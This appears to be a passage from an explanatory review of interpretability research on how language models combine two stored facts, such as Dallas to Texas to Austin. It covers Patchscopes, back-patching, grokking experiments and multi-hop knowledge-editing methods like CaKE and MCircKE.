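A model could instead use a single direct lookup, Austin = G(Dallas, capital of the state containing), without retrieving Texas. This uses fewer layers but needs more storage. For 1,000 cities in 50 states, the step-by-step method needs 1,000 facts about cities and 50 about capitals. To answer the same question about governors, the step-by-step method needs only 50 more facts, while the direct method needs another 1,000. A model might still learn the direct link for common pairs.

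### Where each hop appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this order in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer with a piece missing. In the Dallas example, they would drop the question if the model said "Austin" for "the capital of the state containing is", which would suggest it was guessing a popular answer, or for "the capital of Dallas is", which would suggest it linked Dallas directly to Austin.

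The researchers used Patchscopes to read the model's internal states. This method copies the residual stream at one position into a second prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". The model then tends to name and describe whatever entity the copied activation represents. If it writes about Texas, the researchers count Texas as present in that activation.

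For questions the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared. The column headings use the Dallas question as the example.

| Model | Layers in model | Texas, read at "Dallas" | Austin, read at "is" | Texas, read at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
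| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the source entity well before the answer appeared at the last position. Biran and colleagues also looked for information moving between the two positions, partly by blocking attention from the last position to the source entity across seven layers at a time. At least one of their three tests detected it in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

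The last column fits the hypothesis less well. In three of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at the last position later, on average, than the answer. If the second lookup happens there, "Texas" must arrive in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode. This is only weak evidence against the sequence, since each average covers a different set of questions. The method found the bridge entity at the source position on 46 to 75 percent of questions, but at the last position on only 34 to 75 percent.

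The second lookup also seems to differ from the recall of a single fact. For single facts, Geva and colleagues had found that attention layers usually bring the finished answer to the last position. On two-hop questions, in all six models, MLP blocks were more likely than attention layers to have the model's answer as their top token. This would make sense if attention brings over "Texas" and an MLP block turns it into "Austin", although the two studies used different models.

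### Feeding later states back into earlier layers

If early layers do the first lookup and later layers do the second, the later layers need their own access to facts about capitals. A model might know that Austin is the capital of Texas but store this fact in layers that have already run by the time "Texas" is available. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the residual stream at one position after a late layer, say layer 20.
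2. Run the same question again, but put the saved state into the same position at an earlier layer, say layer 5.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that layers 6 to 20 can work on a state that they have already processed once.

They applied this to questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. In the LLaMA models, patching the last position worked better than patching the source entity. At the last position, patching states from the upper layers into the lower ones worked best, as we would expect if the lower layers hold the missing fact.

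However, these figures count a question as repaired if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so if each patch had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39 percent of questions would appear repaired. Real patches are not independent, and the successful ones clustered in particular layers, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. A good control would be to patch in states from unrelated questions and count how often the correct answer appears.

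Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on questions the model already answered correctly, but this means little because only one of the layer pairs had to preserve the answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to improve a model unless someone can choose the layers in advance. They also expect that other routes to the answer exist.

### The Dallas graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an attribution graph of features. The main connections in the graph are:

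- Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
- Features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital ("say a capital").
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features.
- The "Dallas" features also promote "say Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The model therefore seems to use both routes on the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as genuine two-step reasoning that coexists with a shortcut.

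To check the graph, the researchers changed features in the real model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

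They then took the "California" features from the same question about Oakland. When they inhibited "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some required stronger activation.

The swap is good evidence that the model can use the intermediate state to choose a capital, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through that state. Suppose "Austin" has a score of 6, with 4 coming through "Texas" and 2 directly from "Dallas", while "Sacramento" has 0. Replacing "Texas" with an equally strong "California" gives "Sacramento" 4 and leaves "Austin" with 2. The model now answers "Sacramento", even though a third of the original score for "Austin" bypassed "Texas". Removing "Texas" without replacing it would measure this better, because "Austin" would keep whatever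 score comes directly from "Dallas".

This is also a single prompt, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The middle step across 100 questions

Patel and colleagues ran a broader test in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They used 100 questions that followed the Dallas template, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their automatic grouping found features for the middle step in 97 questions. In two of the other three, the graph contained the features but the system did not group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no features for the middle step.

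Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. The middle step therefore contributes to the answer on ordinary questions as well as on a hand-picked example.

But this does not show that the model looked up the state because the question required it. Early MLP blocks add many attributes to the name of a place, so "Texas" features could become active on "Dallas" even in a question about its mayor. Running the same analysis on questions where the state is irrelevant would test this. Because the grouping ignores layers, the 97 successes also don't show whether the state comes before the capital.

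*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers some evidence from the layers where features appear in its graphs, which include the Dallas and Oakland questions. Early features, at layer 6.3 on average, often carried over when one entity replaced another, while features that promote a particular output were at layer 16.4 on average. This fits the step-by-step view, but a direct route from Dallas to Austin would also end in late output features.

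Arora and colleagues could also change the output of Llama 3.1 8B by steering the neurons they had found for the steps of the Dallas question, so the middle step is not an artefact of using learned features. But individual neurons may be harder to interpret in the smaller model. When Patel and colleagues repeated their analysis with neurons, the system could group only 22 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of the features. On the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons.

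### When the intermediate answer does not appear

The questions above state both relations in words, which may make a model more likely to take two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, left the relations out of their prompts, which gave ten input-output examples and then a new input. In this format, the Dallas question would be a list of pairs such as Miami and Tallahassee, followed by "Dallas".

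Each task has the form g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. The 18 tasks included finding the capital of a landmark's country, the birth year of a film's director, and the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. The analysis covered only cases in which the model could do each step separately and also got the combined answer right. Llama 3 3B had enough such cases for 12 of the tasks.

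To detect the intermediate answer, they applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the top token, 0.5 if it is second, and 0.01 if it is hundredth. They used the highest value across the layers to measure how compositional the processing was. The results fell mostly at the extremes, with 82 percent of examples scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

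In the antonym task, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish word in nearly every example, but in the film task, the director almost never appeared before the birth year. Even similar tasks could differ, such as adding 10 to a number and then doubling it, and adding 100 and then doubling. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the model can apparently answer correctly whether or not the intermediate answer is visible.

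The geometry of the embeddings better predicted how visible the intermediate answer was. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a single shift could take every input in a task to its answer. For example, Dallas might be at (1, 2) in the input space and Austin at (4, 3) in the output space, while Oakland is at (2, 5) and Sacramento at (5, 6). Adding (3, 1) would then take each city to its state capital, so the model could answer without representing either state. They fitted a shift for each task on 100 examples and measured how close it came to the right answers on the rest. The intermediate answer was less visible on tasks where the shift worked better (r² = 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and 0.61 to 0.75 in four other models).

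This relationship is plausible but far from proven. It rests on only 12 tasks in the main model, and r² fell to 0.30 with a version of Patchscopes in place of the logit lens. The fit could also be good just because a task's answers resemble one another. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so a shift toward the average year would come close to all of them without using the film.

The film task may also look more direct than it is, because the lens checks only the first token of the intermediate answer, which for a director is often a common first name. A model could represent Martin Scorsese well without making "Martin" a likely next word. Antonyms are often a single token, so they are easier to detect.

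### When the answer appears before the first step

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted order on longer chains. They used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset, and kept those for which the model got every separate fact and the final answer right. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the subject of the question, with the final answer, read at the last position. Each number is the average layer at which the entity first appeared.

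| Question | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It should be impossible if the model can reach the answer only through that entity and Patchscopes correctly identifies the layer where each appears. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average in both models, as predicted.

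In GPT-J, the averages in the table never show the answer appearing before the first bridge entity. That order shows up only when both entities are read at the last position, where the answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.47 and the first bridge entity at layer 13.00. This is weaker evidence against the step-by-step view, because the model could finish using the first bridge entity at the subject position and never use it at the last position.

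The averages also hide variation between questions. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared first on 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions, so some two-hop questions show inversions even though the average does not. If the first appearances were mostly noise, each entity would come first about half the time. The two-hop and three-hop figures could therefore include a lot of noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the 70 percent.

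Patchscopes can produce common names by chance in early layers, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 10 percent of generated texts most similar to the question. The gap on four-hop questions in Llama shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on whether they applied the filter to the whole dataset or to each question separately. The direction stayed the same, but the size of the effect depends on how one reads the states.

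### Broad recall followed by selection

As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP blocks recall many related entities at once, and later attention layers select the one that fits the question. Recall builds up across layers and across the words of the prompt. By the time the model reaches "is", it has processed "capital", "state" and "Dallas", which together could make "Austin" more likely even if the model has not finished identifying Texas. They compare this early signal to intuition because it can bias the final choice without taking part in the earlier steps.

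They write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible routes, which is approximately

P(Austin) = P(hops) · P(Texas | Dallas) · P(Austin | Texas) + P(direct) · P(Austin | direct)

Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.9, while the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.6. The overall probability of a correct answer on a two-hop question is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the direct route supplies about a quarter of it. If the question has four hops and the other numbers stay the same, the first term falls from 0.57 to 0.46 and the direct route's share rises slightly. This could be why direct recall matters more on longer questions.

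The formula can fit almost any result. The step-by-step view is the case in which the direct route has a weight of zero. The formula also treats the routes as alternatives, whereas a transformer runs all of them in the same pass and can add their effects. Testing the framework would require predicting the weights for a given question before looking inside the model.

Liu and colleagues tested whether early-layer activations at the end of the prompt affect the answer. They added noise to the subject's embedding in one run, then copied single activations from that run into a normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few positions mattered more than those at the subject, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, they mattered much less than those at the subject.

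The two halves of the argument therefore come mainly from different models. Llama shows the clearest inversion, but its early states at the end of the prompt have little effect. The causal effect is stronger in GPT-J, where the answer does not appear before the bridge entity at the subject. The causal test also cannot show which entity matters. An early state at "is" might affect the answer because it contains "Austin", "Texas" or just "Dallas".

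### What a decoded entity shows about use

Patchscopes can find "Austin" in an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it. The method runs the copied state through further layers of the model, which can do part of the computation. If the state contains only "Dallas" and a request for a capital, these layers might produce "Austin" themselves. The same applies to "Texas", so the method can place either entity too early, and the size of the error may differ between the two.

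An entity can also appear in the generated text by chance. Biran and colleagues copied each state into every layer of the second prompt and generated three texts each time, which makes 96 texts per state in a 32-layer model. If each text had an independent 1 percent chance of mentioning a common answer such as "English", at least one would mention it 62 percent of the time. Looking for the first layer at which an entity appears makes this worse, because one chance mention at an early layer is enough to give a false result. Measuring how early an equally common wrong answer appears would provide a baseline.

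Even when an entity is present, the model may not use it. "Austin" could appear in early layers because it often occurs near "Dallas" in text, then contribute nothing while later layers compute the answer from "Texas". We therefore cannot tell from layer order alone which route produced the answer.

Shortcuts could also produce the inversion. The model might associate the subject directly with the answer, or it might guess from the wording, since a long question that asks for an official language will often have the answer "English", whatever the subject. Liu and colleagues excluded questions for which the model lacked one of the separate facts, but a model that has every fact can still use a shortcut. Biran and colleagues' filter would remove many of these cases, but not those in which the shortcut makes the answer more likely without making it the top choice.

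A simple first test is to delete "Dallas" from the question and check whether "Austin" still appears as early at "is". If it does, the early signal comes from the rest of the wording. If it doesn't, asking for "the capital of Dallas" would test whether the model associates Dallas directly with Austin. Repeating the layer analysis on questions that pass both checks would show whether the inversion persists without these shortcuts.

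### An intervention that would separate the two views

To find out which route the model relies on, researchers have to change only the bridge entity. The two views then imply different results.

| Change to the Dallas question | If the answer depends on Texas | If the model recalls Austin directly |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Texas" with "California" before the second lookup | Sacramento | Austin |
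| Remove the early trace of "Austin" at "is" but keep "Texas" | later layers restore "Austin" | "Austin" stays weaker |
| Replace "Texas" after the second lookup | Austin | Austin |

If both routes contribute, the result should fall in between, and the change in logits would indicate their relative strength. The third row is a test of timing, since a bridge entity should stop affecting the answer once the model has used it.

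*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found such a pattern in a model that reasons through a series of hidden steps before answering. The researchers paired problems that ended with the same input but had different intermediate values, then copied the internal state from one problem to the other. At the first three positions, this made the model give the first problem's answer in 90, 80 and 72 percent of cases. By the fifth hidden step, the rate was 0.5 percent.

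An internal state copied from a donor question may already contain that question's answer. A donor question with a different second step can reveal this. For example, one could copy a state from "the governor of the state containing Oakland" into the question about Dallas. If the model names the governor of California, the patch carried over the donor's answer. If it says "Sacramento", the patch probably carried over "California", provided that the model does not associate Oakland directly with Sacramento. Using a lesser-known Californian town would make such a direct association less likely.

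Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a version of this experiment with antonyms, copying states between prompts that required translation into different languages. The patch raised the score of the donor word's antonym in the target language, as we would expect if the model uses the intermediate word. But the copied state evidently contained more than the antonym. The original answer's score fell by nearly five times as much as this score rose, and the donor prompt's own answer, which was in the wrong language, rose slightly more than the antonym in the target language did.

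A narrower swap would avoid much of this problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token at each layer. It starts from the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

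The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives the directions that tend to make the model output each token, either immediately or later. Unlike the logit lens, this corrects for changes between layers in how the model represents information.

To replace "Texas" with "California", one swaps the hidden state's coordinates along the two directions. For example, coordinates of 3.0 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 3.0, while everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. When the researchers suppressed the representations that this lens detects, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that these directions include intermediate results that the model uses.

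Controlling the answer precisely may require changing more than one representation. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) changed the representation of the country in models that answer questions about pictures of national flags. In one multi-hop question about Canada, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". In another, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code from "CPH" to "SIN", Singapore's code, instead of the correct "KIN". Across 40 questions, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, but also changing the representation of the capital gave better control.

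Such a swap would be most informative on four-hop questions where the answer appears early. If the final answer changes to match the new bridge entity, the model still depends on the chain, and the early answer has at most a weak influence on the final one. If the final answer stays the same, even though the same swap reliably changes answers to simpler questions, the model probably has a route that bypasses that entity.

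## Why can a model know two facts and fail to combine them?

A model may recall a fact when asked directly but be unable to use it as the second step of a longer question. One reason is that the second lookup happens in later layers, while training may have stored the fact only in earlier ones. Experiments on small models support this explanation well, but it is less complete for large pretrained models, which sometimes fail even though they can use the second fact in other questions.

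### When the bridge entity arrives too late

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the layer-placement account with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Suppose a 32-layer model stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and John Lennon's spouse in layer 10.

1. At layer 10, the model could look up Lennon's spouse, but it has not yet identified Lennon.
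2. At layer 20, it finds Lennon.
3. Layers 21 to 32 contain nothing about Lennon's spouse, and the pass cannot go back to layer 10.

The same model can answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" because the name is available from the first layer. Writing out "John Lennon" as an intermediate step works for the same reason. Back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, corrects some of these failures, as expected under this account.

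If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so a model that knows both should get about half of such questions right. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a model may store some facts more than once. Accuracy close to zero would need further explanation.

### Why a small model has to learn facts twice

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own and two-hop questions built from 95 percent of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5 percent (the unpractised facts) appeared only on their own.

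The model reached 99 percent accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new questions that combined practised facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. The model never learned to combine unpractised facts, even after 2 million steps.

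Wang and colleagues used patching and the logit lens to find the circuit that formed during grokking. The lower layers retrieve the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers combine it with the second relation to find the answer. Early in training, changing the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had little effect on the answer, so the model had probably memorised the two-hop answers. The effect grew as the model learned to generalise.

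The proposed explanation for the change is that the two-stage circuit needs less storage. The experiment had 38,000 practised facts and 7.2 times as many two-hop training questions, or 273,600. Memorising every fact and every answer takes 311,600 stored items. The two-stage circuit needs at most 76,000, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the circuit that needs less storage, and stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

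This also explains why the model failed when the second step required a fact that had never appeared as a second step in training. The model still found the right bridge entity, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact because nothing in training had led them to store it.

To determine which of two people is younger, by contrast, the model looks up both ages in the lower layers at the same time and compares them in the upper layers. It needs only one copy of each age. After grokking, it could compare people whose ages had never appeared in a comparison during training.

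If the missing copy is the problem, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should help, because a fact learned for the first lookup would then be available for the second. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four. The model learned to combine facts it had not practised combining, though much more slowly than practised ones.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tested the role of practice more precisely by keeping certain facts in the training data but never using them as the second step of a question. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, even though it had seen them in other positions. Facts that appeared more often as a second step also became usable there earlier. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much models of different sizes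 could learn. Its results support the view that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently, but only once if it can use chain of thought.

### Invented facts in pretrained models

Balesni and colleagues looked for the same problem in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a fictional city. Each chain answers a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned the models on both facts from every chain, but included the two-hop question for only 450 chains, with and without written steps. They then asked the models the two-hop questions for the other 243.

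The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and they could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy stayed at chance. The two open models gave the right answers no higher probability than answers randomly swapped in from other questions.

The researchers then tried to store the facts in the right order across the layers. They trained facts like Russ's marriage into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and facts like Hay's birthplace into layers 12 to 24, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. Performance without written steps stayed close to chance. The procedure also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so the result is not conclusive, but it is evidence against layer order being the only obstacle.

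Another experiment rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity, "Hay", at layer 10 when it read "Russ's spouse". Llama learned to do this for the training chains but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers did not improve. The reward could not have taught the second lookup anyway, because it only encouraged Llama to find the bridge entity.

Composition did work under three conditions:

- **Both facts in one training document:** Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly. This is weak evidence of composition, because the document could teach a direct association between Russ and Showing.
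- **Both facts in the prompt:** Llama could combine facts it had just read, even among ten unrelated chains. It did not have to retrieve either fact from its weights.
- **An invented fact followed by a real one:** Llama learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and could then sometimes say who created that person's favourite language.

The last result is the best evidence of latent reasoning, since no text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator. Across 17 such datasets, Llama recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it knew. *The Two-Hop Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, described the failure more broadly in its subtitle, as a failure to learn A→C from A→B and B→C.

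The need for practice could explain this pattern. The model may well have practiced using facts about Scala as a second step when it trained on ordinary text, whereas it had seen Hay's birthplace only as a separate fact. If so, the model should usually fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues did not test that combination.

They suggest instead that the bridge entity has the wrong form. When the model learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. The internal result of the first lookup may not be similar enough to the input the second lookup requires. This could explain why putting the facts in the right layers did not help, but it does not by itself explain why real second facts work better.

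### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect the missing facts to the form of the bridge entity. They repeated the grokking experiment and tested practised and unpractised facts in each position. They also trained looped models, in which the top half of the layers shares weights with the bottom half.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped Llama-style model, real facts |
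|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Unpractised | about 0% | 97% | 74% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | about 0% | 84% | 62% |

In the standard model, only the second fact has to be practised. Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the model learns a single fact. When it learns where Hay was born, the lower layers find "Showing" and pass it up. The upper layers only have to turn it into an output token, so they never learn to get from "Hay" to "Showing", which a two-hop question requires them to do.

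They tested this by blocking attention in layers 6 to 8. On single facts, stopping the last position from attending to the entity did little harm, because the lower layers had already retrieved the answer. On two-hop questions, stopping it from attending to the bridge entity reduced accuracy to almost zero.

An unpractised first fact causes less trouble because the model gradually learns to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's state with one for the same entity from another fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, replacements from practised facts worked, and then those from unpractised facts did too. Accuracy on the corresponding questions rose at about the same time.

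The most direct test of the diagnosis was to train the upper layers on the unpractised facts, using internal states as inputs instead of tokens. This substantially improved both failed cases without showing the model any new two-hop questions. The remedy is laborious because it teaches each fact twice and adds a separate training stage.

The looped model avoids this by reusing the facts in its lower layers, as in Wang and colleagues' weight-sharing experiment, without lengthening the path through the network. Sharing weights also forces the two halves to work with similar inputs. The bridge entity's state at layer 5 was compared with the state at layer 1 when the same entity appeared as a token, and their cosine similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

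These results are strong evidence that looping helps small models, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. An appendix gives a looped model's accuracies on the two cases with an unpractised first fact as only about 80 and 60 percent, while the table gives 97 and 84 percent. A looped model with four layers reached only about 10 percent on the hardest case, possibly because it had too little capacity. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so it is still unknown whether looping would help a large model that has already learned its facts in the usual way.

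### Failures on real facts

Pretrained models fail in more than one way. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, studied two-hop questions for which a model knew both facts, and divided them into three groups. They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity and the answer at the last position. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Model's behaviour | Bridge entity found | Average layer where it first appears | Answer found |
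|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 68% | 13.2 | 57% |
| Fails, but can answer another question through the same bridge entity | 60% | 9.8 | 23% |
| Fails on every such question | 18% | 21.1 | 18% |

The bottom row partly fits the layer-placement account, because when the bridge entity appears, it appears late. But usually it does not appear, which suggests that the model fails to move it to the last position. Copying the state from the earlier position to the last one usually worked best for these questions.

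The middle row is harder to explain by layer placement. The model can do the second lookup, because it does so for another question, and the bridge entity appears earlier than in correctly answered questions. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal is present but too weak. Back-patching worked best here, and they interpret it as strengthening the signal. However, back-patching also gives the model more layers in which to process the state, so its success does not show that the signal was too weak.

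Newer models are better at combining facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested whether models could answer questions without writing out their reasoning, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. Users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its score.

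Gemini scored 60 percent when the question was followed by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, and 46 percent without it. The layer-placement account does not predict this gain. Filler gives the model more positions to work with, but the model still cannot feed a result from layer 20 back into layer 10, because the filler tokens are fixed in advance and contain no intermediate answer. Some of the failures without filler must therefore have had another cause, perhaps an unreliable lookup that benefits from more parallel attempts.

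### Changing one fact and asking a question that depends on it

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model without fully retraining it. It also provides a causal test of how the model uses that fact. If a two-hop answer depends on a stored fact, changing the fact should change the answer.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, an edit to a model changes the citizenship of Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player, from the United States to the United Kingdom. The model then gives the new citizenship when asked directly, but may still answer "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of his country of citizenship. In their tests, the wrong answers varied with the editing method and included "Moscow" and "Birmingham". "Birmingham" suggests that some information about the United Kingdom influenced the answer, but that the model did not retrieve the country's capital.

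The layer-placement account predicts which edits should fail. ROME, an editing method that changes an MLP block in an early layer, should do worse when the edited fact is the second step, because the model looks up that fact in later layers. WISE, which changes a late layer, should do worse when the edited fact is the first step. The table shows accuracy on questions that depend on the edit.

| Method and model | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step |
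|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 17% | 8% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 8% |
| WISE, Llama 3 8B | 50% | 67% |
| WISE, Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 34% |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, although the one for ROME in Qwen is small. But ROME failed on at least 83 percent of questions even when the edit was in the part of the network where the first lookup should happen, so correct placement is not enough. An edit might make the model say "United Kingdom" without producing the internal state that normally leads to "London".

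### Practising the new fact in both positions

*CaKE* (circuit-aware knowledge editing) teaches a model a new fact, such as that a certain person is a citizen of Japan, by fine-tuning on three kinds of text. It trains small matrices added to all the layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Despite its name, the method does not search for a circuit or restrict the edit to one.

1. Plain statements give the fact in several wordings.
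2. Some questions use it as the second step. For example, three people wear different colours, the person in question wears green, and the model must name the country of the person in green.
3. Other questions use it as the first step. A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page mentions the person's country.

Colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the training text does not reveal the answers to test questions about real facts. The method closely follows the finding from the small models, because it trains the model to use the new fact in both positions.

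Yao and colleagues tested it on a version of MQuAKE, whose multi-hop questions depend on edited facts. For Llama 3 8B, the accuracies were:

| Method | Separate steps | Whole question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86% | 16% |
| MEMIT, which edits several early layers | 74% | 10% |
| LoRA on the new facts alone | 65% | 25% |
| IFMET, which edits early and later layers | 75% | 37% |
| CaKE | 90% | 57% |

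IFMET did better than the methods that edit only early layers, as we would expect if the model needs two copies of a fact. CaKE did better than IFMET, but more than 40 percent of its answers were wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, ordinary LoRA got 50 percent of answers right and CaKE got 63 percent, so CaKE's special training text mattered less in the larger model.

The method had little effect on general ability. On four standard benchmarks, the Llama model's scores changed by about one percentage point or less. Generating the training text for the whole dataset took about 10 million tokens and cost about 20 dollars, but each edit also requires 40 to 60 passes over its training text.

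### Restricting an edit to a circuit

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCircKE, a method that searches for a circuit before editing the model. It joins the original facts into a multi-hop prompt and makes a contrast prompt with a different subject. It then scores the model's edges with EAP-IG and keeps the highest-ranked ones, 4,000 in GPT-2 Large. Finally, it applies LoRA only to the weight matrices in that circuit.

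| Model | Multi-hop: CaKE | Multi-hop: MCircKE | Edited fact alone: CaKE | Edited fact alone: MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 35% | 50% | 72% | 65% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 49% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-J | 56% | 59% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 46% | 85% | 88% |

MCircKE had higher multi-hop accuracy than CaKE in all four models, but in the two GPT-2 models it was worse at recalling the edited fact itself. Adding CaKE's training text removed that disadvantage and kept most of the multi-hop gain. In GPT-2 Large, the gain over CaKE was 31 percentage points on two-hop questions, 9 on three-hop questions and 1 on four-hop questions.

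The choice of circuit seems to matter. On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, multi-hop accuracy was 68 percent after editing the circuit, compared with 39 percent after updating the whole model, 26 percent after updating only the MLP blocks, and 15 percent after updating a random set of edges of the same size. Editing the circuit also changed the intermediate step. When the edit changed the first fact in a chain, the new bridge entity's median rank under the logit lens at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34.

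However, the search starts from a multi-hop prompt, so the person editing the model needs to know at least one chain that will use the fact. They may not know which questions will later depend on it. A fairer test would find the circuit with one chain and measure accuracy only on other chains that use the same fact.

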